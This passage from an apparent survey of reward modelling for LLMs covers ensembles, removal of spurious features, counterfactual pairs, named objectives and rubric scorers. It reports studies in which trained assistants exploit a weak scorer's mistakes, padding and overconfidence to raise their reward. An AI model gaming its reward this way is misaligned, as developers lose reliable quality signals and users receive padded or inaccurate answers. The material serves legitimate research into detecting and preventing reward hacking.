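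Using ensemble members with different base models helps, because Christian and colleagues traced much of a reward model's ranking to its base model. But this takes a lot of compute. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes ensembles that need less compute because they add small trainable parts to one shared network. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the members of such ensembles will share more of their errors.

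### Separating spurious variables from intended ones

If developers already suspect a feature, they can try to remove it from the reward. Ng and colleagues do this before any reward training. Their method needs a measurement S of the suspected feature, such as an answer's length. One network turns the text into two groups of hidden variables, and another reconstructs the text from both groups. Training minimises

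reconstruction error + β · (mismatch with the expected distribution) + λ · (dependence between group C and S).

The last term pushes everything related to S out of group C and into the other group. The researchers then train the reward on group C alone.

With enough data and a perfect fit, group C provably contains exactly the information in the intended variables. The proof assumes that the text determines all the hidden variables, and that S affects the spurious variables enough to change their distribution between at least two values of S. Most importantly, a variable counts as intended only if it is statistically independent of S.

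That definition is reasonable for a planted phrase such as "Yes, you are right," but bad for length, because thorough answers tend to be longer. Thoroughness therefore depends on S, so the method would discard it along with the padding.

Ng and colleagues tested the method on the planted flattery described earlier and on shoe reviews. In the training data, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The model had to prefer the correct label, positive or negative, for each review. In the test data, the link between topic and label was weaker or reversed. The table shows the lowest accuracy across all strengths of the link.

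| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group C only | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary, plus a penalty meant to make the reward ignore the suspected feature | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Removing the spurious variables may explain only a small part of the gain on shoe reviews. A reward trained on both groups of variables together already had a lowest accuracy of 55%. But leaving out the spurious group cut a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The second proof covers cases where nobody can measure the suspected feature and the method must rely on differences between raters. It was not tested on text in this work.

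### Counterfactual pairs

A simpler approach is to change the training data. A developer takes an answer, makes a second version that differs only in the suspected feature, and trains the reward model to score the two equally. In other pairs, the style stays the same but one version contains a factual error, and the label favours the correct version. Srivastava and colleagues (2025), whom Ng and colleagues cite, add such pairs to the training data to separate quality from style.

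One such pair can determine weights that a million ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. In the earlier example, the data showed only that the weights on correctness (w₁) and confidence (w₂) add up to 1. Suppose a developer takes an answer with feature values (3, 3), rewrites it in a more hesitant tone so that its values become (3, 1), and labels the two versions equally good. Then 3w₁ + 3w₂ must equal 3w₁ + w₂, so w₂ is 0 and w₁ is 1.

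Counterfactual pairs don't require the suspected feature to be independent of everything good. A developer can pad an answer with repetition and teach the model that padding is worthless, without teaching it that detail is. But the edit must change nothing else. If a language model makes an answer shorter by dropping a useful warning, the label "equally good" teaches the reward model to ignore warnings. (SteerRM used pairs of this kind too, but to find formatting features to switch off in a finished reward model.)

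### Who decides what is spurious

With either method, someone has to choose which feature to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that targeting a feature means declaring it spurious, and that preference data alone can't fully settle whether it is. LMArena users favoured headings and bold type, and a developer who removes that preference is overruling them, perhaps rightly. A list of features that don't matter can be wrong or incomplete, just like the lists engineers used to write of features that do.

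Removing one feature can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model against a current reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
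| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. The model probably became more confident because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, with four runs for each setting.

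*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction succeeds, shifts the bias to another feature, or lowers the true reward. Developers therefore have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, or at least select the policy's answers that score highest on it, and then measure both quality and other suspected features. The paper surveyed 30 published methods and found none for which all of this had been reported.

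### Naming the objectives

Developers can build a reward from named parts instead of removing features from an unreadable one. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts separate ratings for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network weights each rating according to the question, so safety can count for more when somebody asks about medicines. The final score is again a weighted sum, and a developer can see how much each objective contributed.

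The names describe the ratings that the network learned to predict, not how it predicts them. If raters often gave long answers high marks for correctness, the predicted correctness rating may rise with length. A developer who sets the weight on verbosity to 0 would then still be rewarding length through the correctness rating. Similarly, a robot's taught feature for "closeness to the laptop" could actually measure height above the table.

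### Rubrics and their scorers

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A language model, the scorer, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Suppose the rubric for a question about a painkiller gives a weight of 5 to stating the maximum daily dose, 3 to warning about alcohol, and −2 to recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that states the dose but doesn't warn about alcohol earns 5 points, plus 2 for avoiding the combination. Its reward is 7 out of a possible 10 points, or 0.7.

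People can read and edit the criteria, but how the scorer applies them is hidden. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, instructs its scorer to reply only whether a criterion is present, without explaining why. The scorer is a learned judge, so an assistant can exploit its mistakes as it can a reward model's.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria the scorer had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

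| Field and scorer | Agreement with the three judges' majority before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak scorer | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong scorer | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, weak scorer | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong scorer | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

Even with 82.9% agreement, most of what the medical model had newly learned by the end of training was how to get credit from the scorer's mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model with the strong scorer kept improving to the end, so rubrics can produce real progress when the scorer is good.

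The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The scorer gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion required. The strong scorer made about a seventh as many mistakes, divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. A still better scorer would therefore probably make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. The three judges might also share some of these errors, in which case the count is too low.

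### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect scorer would miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong scorer. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

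The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) distinguishes such criteria from those that require an answer to avoid something, which the scorer must check against the whole text. An assistant can meet more criteria of the first kind by adding claims, and a false or irrelevant claim doesn't lower the score if no criterion penalises it. As in the lava problem, the reward omits a penalty it needs. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because their evidence for it is a correlation.

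*Rubricon* (2026) tries to fill such gaps. A model writes an answer that satisfies the current rubric, a reviewer lists what the answer is missing, and another step turns the valid omissions into new criteria. This should catch omissions visible in a single answer if the reviewer notices them, but a policy in training may produce answers with faults that the sample answer doesn't have.

Even the criteria written in a rubric may not all affect training. A common training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion doesn't affect which answers score above average. *RuACT* (2026) found this in 60.9% of cases while training a small model on medical questions. No answer met the criterion in 25.2% of cases, and all of them did in 35.7%. Someone reading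 the rubric can therefore easily overestimate how much of it shapes the assistant.

### A reward model that favours long answers

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its true quality plus 0.01 points per word, and its developer doesn't know about the length bonus. One user asks for the time zone in Lisbon. A correct 10-word answer and a padded 300-word answer both have a quality of 3, but they score 3.1 and 6. Another user asks how to appeal a parking fine. A 40-word answer that leaves out the deadline has a quality of 1 and scores 1.4, while a full 300-word answer has a quality of 3 and scores 6. A good correction would stop rewarding the padding but still prefer the full answer about the fine.

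An ensemble trained on the same comparisons would probably not reveal the problem. If its five models add between 0.008 and 0.012 points per word, they all score the padded answer higher, by 2.3 to 3.5 points. These margins are so similar that the developer would have no reason to investigate.

If the data allow any reward from −0.01 to +0.01 per word, worst-case planning, in the style of inverse reward design, would judge each answer by its lowest possible score. The padded answer about Lisbon scores 3 − 3 = 0 at worst and the short one 2.9, so the short one wins. But the full answer about the fine also scores 0 at worst, while the incomplete one scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the same caution favors the answer that leaves out the deadline.

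| Method | Padded answer about Lisbon | Full answer about the fine | What the developer must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on the same data | Still wins | Wins | Nothing |
| Worst-case planning | Loses | Loses | Which rewards are possible |
| Hidden variables independent of length | No longer gains from length | May lose its advantage, because thoroughness goes with length | That length is the problem |
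| Counterfactual pairs with padding | No longer gains from padding | Wins | That padding is the problem |
| Rubric with "states the time zone" and "gives the deadline" | Ties with the short answer | Wins, if the scorer is accurate | What each question requires |

Counterfactual pairs work best here, but only because the developer in this row already suspects padding. The developer could come to suspect it from ArmoRM's verbosity rating or from a plot of scores against length. Even after the correction, the assistant may still learn to raise its score by sounding certain about the deadline when it isn't.

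The developer doesn't need a theory about length to write the rubric, but its two criteria don't reward brevity. The developer could add a third, "no longer than necessary". But if every answer the assistant tries during training is too long, none meets the new criterion, and it has no effect until the assistant tries a shorter one.
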